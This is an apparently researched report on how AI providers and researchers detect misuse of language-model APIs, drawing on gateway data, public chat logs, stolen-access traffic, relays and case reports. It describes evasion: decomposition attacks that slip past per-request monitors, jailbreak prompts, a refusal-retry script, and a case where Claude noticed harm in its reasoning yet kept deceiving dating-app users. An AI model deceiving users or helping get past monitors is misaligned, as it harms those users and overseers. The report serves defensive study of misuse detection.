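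Anthropic can follow a job from beginning to end in Claude Code, which it runs itself, but it cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session of an agent's work. In the API study, it therefore had to score actions one at a time, so a decomposition attack, in which each step looks ordinary, might get low scores throughout. Sampling individual calls also gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps, such as coding agents that edit a file repeatedly.

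### The view from two gateways

A gateway can observe use of many developers' models at once. The largest published count of this kind, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), analyses billions of requests, containing over 100 trillion tokens, that passed through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 300 models. Most of the analysis covers the 13 months to November 2025. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in it. Both companies benefit from evidence that developers use many models and switch readily between them, because gateways are built for that kind of use. *State of AI* calls the platform a representative lens on how people use language models, although it concedes that a gateway misses models that people run on their own machines. A gateway also misses businesses that deal directly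 with a model's developer.

The researchers had only metadata, such as times, models and token counts. To learn what requests were about, they relied on labels that OpenRouter had produced for about 0.25% of prompts, drawn from customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount. A Google text classifier assigned each label from, at most, the first 1,000 characters of the prompt. That is roughly 250 tokens, or perhaps 4% of a typical prompt by the time the average had grown from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000. Since a system prompt normally comes first, some labels may describe the customer's product rather than what the end user wanted.

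By this measure, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. The starting figure is doubtful because, according to the paper, consistent labels became available only in May. Counting tokens also makes programming look larger than counting requests would. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. If the same ratio holds for whole requests, half of all tokens corresponds to only a fifth to a quarter of requests, so a detector that scores each request would process far fewer coding jobs than the token share suggests.

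Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are used quite differently from Anthropic's. They handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and roughly 52% of their use was roleplay, meaning interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters. Programming came second with 15 to 20%. The roleplay category also includes everything Google's classifier labels "Adult", for which the study gives no separate figure. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for such stories partly because content filters restrict them less. Violent or sexual fiction that might stand out on an API used mainly for coding and office work could therefore be ordinary traffic on a service that hosts open models.

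A second gateway study covers a mostly Chinese market. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used sampled logs from October to December 2025 from AI Ping, a service that routes requests to companies hosting open-weight models. They mainly wanted to compare the hosts' speed, price and reliability. Several of them work for the company behind AI Ping, which they disclose as a potential conflict of interest. They published no prompts, account details or total volumes, and only some of the requests had task labels.

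In Li and colleagues' published comparison of 16 model families, five families received 87.4% of the requests, and about 89% of requests came from within China. Input and output lengths varied greatly among the labelled requests. News tasks tended to have long inputs and short answers, while creative writing tasks had long inputs and long answers. The paper's totals for about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, work out to an average of roughly 700 tokens of input and 440 of output per request. OpenRouter's average prompt was almost nine times as long as that average input, so a length that would be unusual on one service could be typical on the other.

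### Volume and timing as warning signs

Request volume on AI Ping was lowest between six and eight in the morning, Beijing time, and highest between three and four in the afternoon, with a second plateau in the evening. Between nine and eleven at night, the number of active users rose again, but requests did not rise in proportion. Li and colleagues think that batch jobs and automated workflows cause much of the weekday peak, and that a few heavy users may account for the particularly strong afternoon peak in Beijing. If so, requests can surge while the number of people using the service hardly changes.

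Anthropic found similar rhythms once it began sampling traffic continuously instead of one week at a time. In its latest edition, from June 2026, personal use of its chat and office products rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Personal use also rises at weekends in API traffic, but from a lower starting point. Outside events can cause much larger changes. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and most of the increase had disappeared by 16 April.

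Some changes in API use last. In the three months to February 2026, two categories at least doubled their share of API traffic. These were automated trading and market monitoring, and sales outreach, which includes researching potential customers and drafting emails to people who have never heard of the sender. Someone preparing a mass fraud would need much the same research and many of the same drafts. An alarm triggered by an unusually high number of emails to strangers in a provider's traffic would have picked up the growth of an ordinary business practice.

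Automation is a weak signal of misuse because it is also common in innocent use. By Bayes' rule, a sign raises the odds of misuse by the ratio of its frequency among misuse requests to its frequency among innocent ones. Suppose that every misuse request on an API is automated, and that 77% of innocent requests are too. Learning that a request is automated then raises the odds of misuse by a factor of only 1/0.77, or about 1.3. If 1 in 100,000 of all requests is misuse, about 1.3 in 100,000 automated requests would be. In the chat app, where about half of use is automated, the factor would be about 2, which is still small.

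A very high rate of automation can still help draw attention to a group of accounts. While comparing chat use across US states in August 2025 for an economic study, Anthropic found that Utah had the second-highest use per head, after the District of Columbia. When its researchers looked further, a notable fraction of Utah's activity appeared possibly linked to coordinated abuse. The state also had a much higher share of fully delegated tasks than average. Anthropic mentions this in a footnote, gives no details of the suspected abuse and says its checks suggest that the activity did not drive the report's results. The researchers noticed the pattern from Utah's unusual total, without a misuse classifier. The same pattern would be harder to notice in API traffic, where fully delegated work is the norm.

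In the same study, California had unusually many requests for help with basic arithmetic. Anthropic suggests that these may have been abuse or tests of the model's abilities, but the totals are not enough to tell which.

Li and colleagues found that some hosts returned a success code and an empty reply when a request failed. A monitor that counted failures by status code would miss these failures, and one that treated empty replies as suspicious would flag customers who had done nothing unusual.

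### Sensitive subjects and a customer's own baseline

The higher-risk tool calls in Anthropic's study include some in security, medicine, finance and laboratory chemistry, fields with many legitimate uses. A provider that flagged requests because of their subject alone would mostly flag professionals.

Comparing a request with the customer's own history could be more informative than comparing it with requests across the whole platform. Code for scanning a network would be routine from a security company's key but odd from the shoe shop's key, which has so far sent only questions about orders and returns. The shop might have been lying about its business, or someone might have stolen the key.

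The method would have its own false alarms. The shop might have hired a programmer who used its key for an unrelated project, or adopted a coding agent that changed the length, timing and subject of its traffic overnight. How often this happens matters a great deal for the method. The published counts cover whole platforms, regions or categories of work, so an outsider cannot tell from them how much one innocent customer's traffic normally varies from week to week.

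### What the totals leave out

These studies leave out small groups by design. In its analysis of chat use in August 2025, Anthropic published figures for a country or a task only if they rested on at least 15 conversations from at least 5 accounts. For a cluster of similar requests, the minimum was 500 conversations and 250 accounts. If 1 conversation in 100,000 were misuse, a sample of a million would contain about 10 cases in total, fewer than even the lower minimum of 15. A much larger campaign would also be left out if it came from fewer than 250 accounts. The agent study likewise left out clusters with too few tool calls or customers.

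The limits protect customers' privacy, since a cluster of requests from a single company could reveal what that company was working on. But a new kind of misuse would also look at first like a few accounts doing something nobody else does, so a provider that wants to discover it needs a different analysis from the one it can safely publish.

Before counting, Anthropic also excluded from the chat sample any conversations that its systems had flagged as potential violations of its rules. This suits a study of the economy, but it means that nobody can use the sample to work out how common misuse is, and any misuse left in it is what the detectors missed.

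The counts also leave out whole groups of customers. The August 2025 API sample came from customers who made up roughly half of Anthropic's direct API usage. Anthropic states that the analysis complied with its contracts, but it does not describe the other half. That half may well include customers with the strictest data agreements, whose work could be more sensitive than average. The sample also excludes traffic that reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, because Anthropic counts only what customers send to it directly. OpenRouter's labels cover only people who accepted a discount for sharing their data, and someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to decline.

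The labels also can't show intent. Even when a classifier correctly labels a request "draft a sales email", the label doesn't show whether the product exists.

Outsiders have had little chance to check or extend these counts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real use is concentrated in a handful of labs, whose published analyses often answer the labs' own questions. In a pilot earlier that year, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies, collected the data, and gave them aggregate results to analyse independently. Researchers who want to read actual conversations must use public datasets, which Anthropic says are skewed toward more casual use.

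## What openly collected and stolen-access logs show

Two public datasets, each with about a million conversations, show what people typed into chatbots in 2023 and early 2024. Academic researchers collected both by offering free chatbot access and keeping the conversations. Outsiders have also examined traffic sent with stolen credentials and tested the intermediaries that pass requests from users to providers. None of these sources is a representative sample of API customers, so the figures depend heavily on who had a reason to use each service.

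### Two free chatbots

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two chatbots that the researchers ran from April 2023 to May 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and demonstration apps. The chatbots were free and required no account. Visitors first had to accept an agreement about the collection and sharing of their data, then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish it. The public release has 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 network addresses. It includes the visitor's country, state and browser details, but the addresses are hashed.

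The chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the API, so these visitors were end users of an API customer, like the players of AI Dungeon. Every request repeated the earlier conversation. The researchers joined 2.7 million logged turns (a turn is one message and its reply) into whole conversations by matching the repeated text, IP addresses and browser details. Some visitors' IP addresses changed during a conversation. A provider that sees only the customer's server would have had to match the turns mostly by their text.

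Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 from 210,479 IP addresses. Their website let people chat with one model or compare two side by side, again for free and without registration. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use. About half the conversations were with one version of Vicuna, an open-weight model that was the site's default.

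### How much the moderation tools flagged

The WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M teams both ran OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that scores text for sexual content, harassment, hate, violence and self-harm. It flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, it flagged at least one message, from the user or the model, in 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the total.

These figures describe the models and users of 2023 and early 2024, and they measure offensive text more than misuse. The tool put 88.5% of the flagged user messages in WildChat in its sexual category, which can include fiction about consenting adults. The tool would not flag a polite, well-written phishing email.

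Even for offensive text, the count depends on the tool. Zhao and colleagues also ran Detoxify, an open-source classifier, which flagged 8.12% of user messages. Only 3.73% were flagged by both tools, while 10.46% were flagged by at least one. The researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool missed many toxic messages.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many toxic messages both tools missed. Detoxify flagged 62% of what OpenAI's tool flagged (3.73 out of 6.05). If it caught the same share of all toxic messages, its 8.12% would imply a true share of about 13%. This assumes that every flag is correct and that the tools make mistakes independently. The estimate would be too high if some flags are false, and too low if both tools tend to miss the same subtle messages.

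Zheng and colleagues also found harmful messages that OpenAI's tool had missed. They built a test of 110 messages, mostly such misses, and ran a newer version of the tool on it. The newer version had an F1 score of 0.36, while GPT-4 with written instructions scored 0.71 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The test was deliberately hard, since the older version had missed the toxic messages in it, so the newer version's score is weak evidence of its recall on ordinary traffic.

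Many WildChat users were trying to jailbreak the model, or trick it into producing what its developer had trained it to refuse. They often pasted in exact copies of prompts already circulating online. The most common one, "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. A moderation tool flagged 62% of the model's replies to it, a sign that the jailbreak had worked. "Do Anything Now" had more users, 531, but only 16% of the replies to it were flagged. A provider can detect exact copies of known prompts with little computation and few false alarms, but this method misses newly written ones.

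The logs also allow a crude check on a safeguard. In April and May 2023, the tools flagged a larger share of the chatbot's messages than of the users'. After June, the chatbot's share fell sharply and the users' share was larger. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a model update that OpenAI released on 27 June. They had no comparison group, but the users' messages give a rough idea of what people were asking for.

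### Who turned up

The share of flagged messages varies enormously with the way researchers obtained the conversations. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's tool over several datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the conversations | User messages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users chose which conversations to share | 0.16% |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers wrote prompts for a public project | 0.53% |
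| LMSYS-Chat-1M (sample of 1,000) | Free site for trying and comparing models | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Free, anonymous access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 6.05% |

The highest figure is nearly 40 times the lowest, even though ShareGPT and WildChat both contain conversations with OpenAI's models. People who shared their chats through ShareGPT presumably left out the embarrassing ones. WildChat's anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid under their own names, and links on Reddit also brought it visitors from particular communities.

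*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that some people may have used WildChat to mask their activity, because OpenAI could not then ban their own network addresses. If so, the dataset contains misuse that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI directly, and its misuse rate overstates the rate for both OpenAI's chat app and a typical API customer. The consent screens, by contrast, would have kept some sensitive conversations out, because anyone planning a serious crime or handling a company's confidential documents had good reason to leave on reading that the conversation might be published.

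Free access to many models attracts people who want to test them. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reanalyses 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It treats them as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated early on.

The model offered may also matter. In Zheng and colleagues' counts for individual models, 3% of conversations with the default version of Vicuna contained flagged user messages, compared with 23% of those with a larger version. Both versions usually complied with such requests, so willingness to answer doesn't explain the gap. Casual visitors would mostly have stayed with the default, while people who wanted explicit stories may have sought out the larger model. A few heavy users could also have produced much of the difference, because the counts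 include repeated prompts.

Heavy users also affect which tasks appear most common. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that story writing was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat, but requests for explanations were most common when they took only one conversation from each IP address.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares WildChat-4.8M, a larger release that runs to July 2025, with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among people who used either service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%. WildChat's users as a whole most resembled Copilot's most active users. The version of WildChat-4.8M used in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) leaves out toxic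 conversations, so it can't be used to update the older toxicity figures.

### Personal data in the published logs

Zhao and colleagues removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details before publishing WildChat. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a commercial detector over a sample of the English conversations and still found personal data in more than 70% of the queries. Nearly half of the translation requests contained personal data, probably because people paste in whole letters and documents.

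The 70% figure overstates the danger because it includes the names of organisations and fictional characters, and because the detector sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. None of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were bank account numbers, but most were access tokens for services such as Telegram, which a thief might be able to use. Almost 15% of the conversations touched on a sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that a search for names and numbers would miss.

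Later work suggests that removing identifying details is not enough to protect users' privacy. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million ChatGPT messages. They removed the messages in which users stated their demographic details, then had a language model guess each person's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. The model guessed correctly for people who fitted its assumptions but assigned the wrong traits to others. An investigator who profiled suspicious accounts this way could make the same mistakes.

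### Scripts among the conversations

WildChat became less like a chatbot log as it grew, apparently because people were using the free chatbot as an API. Hicke and Tomlinson found 774 templates, which they defined as identical 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. Conversations with these openings make up 39% of WildChat-4.8M. Most of the biggest templates appeared in sudden bursts after September 2024. One, used about 200,000 times, was an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a gaming group's chat. Others were for sorting job advertisements, translating recipes into French or labelling financial text.

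This helps the study of API traffic, because the published counts contain no prompts from automated work. Three of the ten most common templates tell the model to ignore all previous instructions. In these templates the phrase introduces requests to assess or summarise job advertisements and to write about films, though it is also a familiar sign of an attempt to hijack a model. A filter that looked for the phrase would have flagged nearly 73,000 conversations from these three templates alone, although none of the templates shows any sign of an attack.

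Luo, Shen and Wu, in *LPDetective*, presented a method in 2025 for finding such scripts without knowing the templates beforehand. It works in five steps:

1. Group the messages by the technical fingerprint of the sender.
2. Compare every pair of messages in a group. The distance between two messages is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other, divided by the length of the longer message.
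3. Merge similar messages into clusters, starting with the closest. The distance between two clusters is that of their least similar pair, and merging stops once it passes a threshold. The authors' preferred setting is 0.05, or five changes in a 100-character message.
4. Turn each cluster into a pattern by keeping the shared text and replacing the parts that differ with a wildcard.
5. Check new messages against the stored patterns, add up the risk weights of those that match, and block the message if the total reaches 1.

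In one example, several messages told the model that it was an Amazon seller planning an advertising campaign, and only the product's name changed. The resulting pattern is the same instruction with a blank for the product's name. A keyword index lets the program skip most of the stored patterns, so it can check 1,000 messages in about 0.3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for the most accurate of the other methods.

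| Data | Messages | Share from bots | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Copilot, one day in March 2024 | 118,000 | 28.2% | 94.6% | 93.4% |
| WildChat | 15,783 | 15.8% | 93.8% | 92.4% |
| ChatLog, another set of ChatGPT conversations | 28,412 | 14.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |

The Copilot labels came from Microsoft's existing bot rules, which use clues such as mouse movements and the reputation of a network address, so the result shows that text patterns can largely reproduce those rules, including any mistakes in them. For the other two datasets, three engineers labelled each message by hand and nearly always agreed. They were looking for the same kind of repetition as the program, which makes the high scores less surprising.

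The 95% precision also depends on bots being common. The Copilot figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 2%. If bots sent only 1% of messages, precision would fall to about 31%.

API providers face a greater difficulty, because their paying customers send templates all the time. Luo and colleagues call the senders on Copilot abusers because bots were using up computing power on a service meant for people. Most of the common templates there were harmless, such as writing and translating example sentences, although some involved pornography or gambling. The method could still help connect accounts, since a pattern learned from one sender will match the same script sent by another. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it may be slow to recognise new patterns. A sender who had a language model reword every prompt would probably escape detection.

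### What people did with stolen access

People who use stolen credentials have not agreed to be studied, and someone else pays for their requests. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes traffic that thieves sent to Amazon Bedrock through other people's AWS accounts. Sysdig, which coined the term "LLMjacking" for this kind of theft, sells cloud security software, so it benefits when customers take the threat seriously. Its estimate that a victim could lose more than $100,000 a day assumes heavy use of the most expensive models of the time.

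About 95% of the prompts were role-play, mostly sexual. English was the main language, at 80%, followed by Korean at 10%. Other requests included solving a puzzle and extracting text from images, mainly of adult content. A student at a Russian university used a stolen account for a graduation project about a chatbot for timetables and grades, apparently because sanctions had blocked legal access.

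Sysdig could read prompts only where the thief had not checked whether the account was logging them. Some thieves checked and avoided accounts that were, while others switched the logging off. People with more to hide than a sexual story would be most likely to take these precautions, so the remaining 5% may understate serious misuse by a wide margin.

The 95% is also a share of prompts, and a long role-play session produces many prompts. Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests, including 61,000 within three hours on 11 July 2024 and 15,000 on another day that month. If the prompts it could read came in similar bursts, a few people or scripts may have sent most of them.

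Even so, role-play could be a useful sign of theft where ordinary customers rarely do it. If it makes up 95% of stolen traffic and about 5% of a provider's ordinary API traffic (roughly the share of arts and entertainment tasks in Anthropic's August 2025 sample), seeing it multiplies the odds of theft by about 19. On OpenRouter's open-weight models, where role-play was about half of ordinary use, the factor would be less than 2. These sources define their categories differently and cover different years, so the numbers are only illustrative.

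One script that Sysdig recovered searched each reply for phrases such as "I don't feel comfortable" and started again whenever it found one. A provider would see a run of nearly identical requests that ended partway through a refusal. This pattern doesn't depend on the subject of the requests, but an ordinary program that retries failed requests could look similar. Some of the role-play prompts also began by claiming to be part of an authorised security test, which any user can do.

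Many of the people writing the prompts may have bought access rather than stolen it themselves. Sysdig describes a market in which sellers put keys, some of them stolen, behind a reverse proxy, which forwards customers' requests without revealing the key. When the key is stolen, the provider receives many strangers' conversations under the victim's account.

Researchers can use decoys instead of relying on victims' logs. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes a decoy server that imitates a language model API and records attacks at four points on two networks. The server attracts people looking for badly protected servers, who may differ from people who buy stolen access to a commercial model. A decoy API key would better capture the buyers' behaviour.

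### Relays between the user and the provider

Not every intermediary uses stolen keys. Relays, like gateways, forward users' requests to a model provider and can read and change the text on the way. People use them for lower prices, easier payment or access to models unavailable in their region. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both.

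For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They asked each question five times through the relay and through the official API. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave noticeably different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). At one cheap relay, answers sold as coming from Claude Opus 5 were right 41% of the time in the first round, compared with 100% through the official API.

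If a relay sends a request for Claude to another company's cheaper model, that company, rather than Anthropic, receives the request and can check it for misuse. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether relays were substituting models, since altered instructions or settings can also lower accuracy. Their test could also miss substitution. In simulations where a related, cheaper OpenAI model replaced Astra in a quarter of the answers, the test detected the difference only 4% of the time.

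The provider may also receive text that differs from what the user wrote. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. The relays may have added hidden instructions or counted tokens differently. If they added text, a classifier at the provider might be scoring a short question along with pages of instructions the user didn't write. In the first round of tests, four relays also returned tool calls that the request had explicitly forbidden, though none did so in a repeat test 11 to 18 days later. A tool call in a log is therefore weak evidence of what the end user asked for.

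Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 replies to harmless coding and set-up requests. They excluded relays that required cryptocurrency, large deposits or a language other than English, though someone avoiding identification may prefer those relays. They also measured only what came back to the user, so they couldn't tell how many people share a relay's account or what those people ask for.

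Some intermediaries, called anonymising proxies, deliberately hide their users by removing the network address and other identifying data, but they leave the prompt readable. Pham and colleagues tested whether a provider could still recognise users by comparing anonymous conversations with earlier ones from known accounts. They converted each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looked for the closest match. When they allowed the method to wrongly match at most 10% of unknown users to an account, it correctly identified at least one conversation for up to about 10% of known WildChat users. In a set of programmers' conversations with coding agents, it did so for 50 to 75% of roughly 30 known users. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style made almost no difference.

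The same method could produce many false matches if an investigator used it to find a banned customer who has returned through a proxy. Suppose that 1,000 of a proxy's 10,000 users have accounts known to the provider. At the WildChat rates, the method would correctly identify up to 100 of those 1,000 and could wrongly match up to 900 of the other 9,000 to somebody else's account.

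## What case reports of disrupted misuse reveal

Model providers publish case reports of misuse they have found and stopped. The reports describe particular people or groups, what they asked a model to do and, sometimes, how an investigator noticed them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026), a large recent collection, covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

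According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads come from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, partner organisations and public sources. Investigators then read the activity and try to work out who is behind it. The clues in the published cases fall into five groups, all of which also turn up in innocent use: the content of a single request, sequences of requests that look harmless one at a time, links between accounts, network and timing patterns, and evidence from outside the platform.

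### The content of a single request

In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier for dangerous biology blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter how well chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months, spreads and escapes immunity. A vaccine researcher could write much the same text, because knowing which mutations make a virus worse helps in designing treatments. Anthropic looked further because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

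The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models. The platform usually accessed Claude through an API service with zero data retention, but its developers also used accounts outside that service.

A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application proposed research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, and the classifier did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus. The text of a request can show what a scientist proposes to study, but it is much weaker evidence of the scientist's motive.

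Some people reveal their misuse by describing their work to the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, its threat report of October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian influence operation that used ChatGPT accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to produce campaign material, so a detector built to recognise propaganda would have found little to flag.

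The operators' reports described a research centre in Latin America that they appear to have run through an invented person. Staff at a real think tank write similar progress reports to their funders. The centre also had real employees. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), they did their research in good faith and apparently had no idea that they were working for Russians. If any of them had used ChatGPT for that research, their requests would have been honest and looked honest.

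Political opinions are especially poor evidence of misuse. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. A resident worried about their electricity bill might ask for the same comment. OpenAI objected to the campaign's hidden origin and called the debate itself legitimate. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in that debate, so there is good reason to want evidence beyond the comments themselves.

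Sometimes the deception happens entirely outside the API traffic. A Chinese app studio advertised more than 20 dating apps as fully human but used Claude, through API resellers, to play the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them and about 2.36 million messages. The system prompt resembled one for an ordinary companion app, whose users know that they are talking to a machine. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, but stayed in character in its replies. A monitor that read only the replies would have missed those warnings.

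### Requests that look harmless one at a time

A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for supplier lists, price enquiries and tender documents. Anthropic calls each of these requests mundane, and purchasing clerks at import firms send similar ones. Reading the requests together revealed the misuse. The emails to suppliers presented the buyer as an unnamed research organisation, while briefings to the user's director described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. The likely customers were Russian government bodies and defence companies. Anthropic says that browser automation agents handled part of the work, but not which of its products the user had.

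In Anthropic's Yemen case, a group in the north of the country was working on three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket, and used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in place of software engineers. Members had one copy of the model write code, another do research and another review the code. They spread the work over many sessions, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. A session on estimating a vehicle's position or running a flight simulation could equally come from a drone manufacturer or a university rocketry club.

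The group also test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours its members asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the group during an internal investigation into suspected weapons development and does not say which session first attracted attention.

Anthropic's account of an Iranian malware developer, who used free accounts on the Claude chat app, allows a rough comparison between openly malicious requests and ordinary-looking ones. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the developer asked for small pieces of web development, the kind of work honest programmers do every day.

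Investigators who start from an institution instead of a text mostly find legitimate work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harm. That count is one of the few figures in the September report that include the innocent activity an investigator had to read through.

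### Links between accounts

In Bangladesh, one person used 29 accounts to generate fabricated news in support of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. A custom program sent the requests through the API, each time asking for the same batch of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts. That is about 100 batches, or between three and four per account, so no single account would have stood out for its volume. Anthropic discovered the operation in an internal investigation and has since built detectors based on its behaviour.

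A marketing agency might also run one program through a separate account for each client. If the agency paid for all of the accounts with one company card, the payment records would link them too. Shared code and payment are good evidence that accounts belong together, but they don't show whether the work is honest.

An account's link to a group can be misleading evidence of misuse. In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a small freelance team in Russia used Claude Code to develop software for a swarm of armed drones. Anthropic connected nine accounts to the group and found that eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

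When someone steals an API key, the account records lead to the victim. A French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys. A sudden change in an account can therefore be more revealing than its owner's name. SecurityBrief US describes a case from a Google report of September 2026 in which an intruder entered a company's cloud account, switched on AI services and asked to use more computing hardware, though a company launching its first AI product would do the same.

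### Network and timing patterns

Anthropic disrupted three linked surveillance operations that it attributes to people connected with local police and state security bodies in China. In one, a city's cyber police unit used Claude Code to produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. Anthropic does not name the product used in the other two. Two of the three shared an exit node of a commercial VPN, which routes many subscribers' traffic through common servers. A model provider sees the server's address instead of the subscriber's own, and that address is the same for everyone using the server.

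Suppose 5,000 of a provider's accounts connect through one exit node and ten of them belong to a surveillance operation. Flagging accounts by address alone would have a precision of 0.2%. If all ten write daily briefings in a particular government format, and one innocent account in 1,000 does too, then about five innocent accounts would share both features, and flagging only accounts with both would raise precision to 67%. The true precision would be lower because the two features aren't independent. People who need a VPN to reach Claude from China are more likely than other customers to write Chinese official documents.

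Regular timing is just as ambiguous. Another Chinese operation had Claude turn 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into briefings that listed dissidents and foreign media as threats to stability. The process was largely automated and ran in Claude's code execution environment, which lets the model run programs. The volume and regularity led Anthropic to suspect that a bureaucracy was behind it, but a press-monitoring company that sends clients a digest every morning would produce much the same pattern.

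The timing of posts on the public web can also help reveal misuse. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that had used a Claude account to write and rewrite their articles. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Real newspapers also do this when they carry the same news agency story, but these sites ran on shared hosting behind a single deployment, and their reporters did not exist. Anthropic does not say whether the agency used the API, though the agency always asked for output in the same machine-readable format.

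### Tips and evidence from outside the platform

A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner, led Anthropic to an operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, was using Claude to write material for a radio station, with instructions to include pro-Russian and anti-French talking points. Most of the material looked like a local journalist's work. The tip revealed who was directing it, which the text didn't show because a real journalist at the station could hold the same opinions and ask for help with the same scripts.

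In a Kenyan case, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic after seeing someone it had already dealt with return to its platform. Anthropic then found an account that had been producing political posts in batches of exactly 50, written to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary people. Legitimate commercial marketing can look similar, and the same account used the identical template to promote retail brands. Anthropic does not say which product was used in either the Kenyan or the Central African case.

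Tips between providers matter because people combine models from different companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. The October 2025 report of the same name describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In the dating-app case, Claude wrote the conversations, a small model from another company suggested replies for hired workers, and a third model made the pictures.

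Outside evidence can also confirm what a provider suspects. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The system closely matched one in a leaked sales brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023. The brochure described fake accounts for entering private chat groups, whereas a university group studying public opinion might also sort posts by place and political leaning.

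Google's security staff also investigate break-ins, which gives the company another source of evidence. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, as well as on Gemini and the group's own research. An investigation that starts from a victim's computer can uncover misuse that no classifier flagged. In February, Google described HONESTCUE, a malware family that experimentally uses Gemini's API to generate code for the next stage of an attack. Analysts who take such malware apart can find the connection to the API, while the requests Gemini receives could resemble those from any legitimate application that generates code while it runs.

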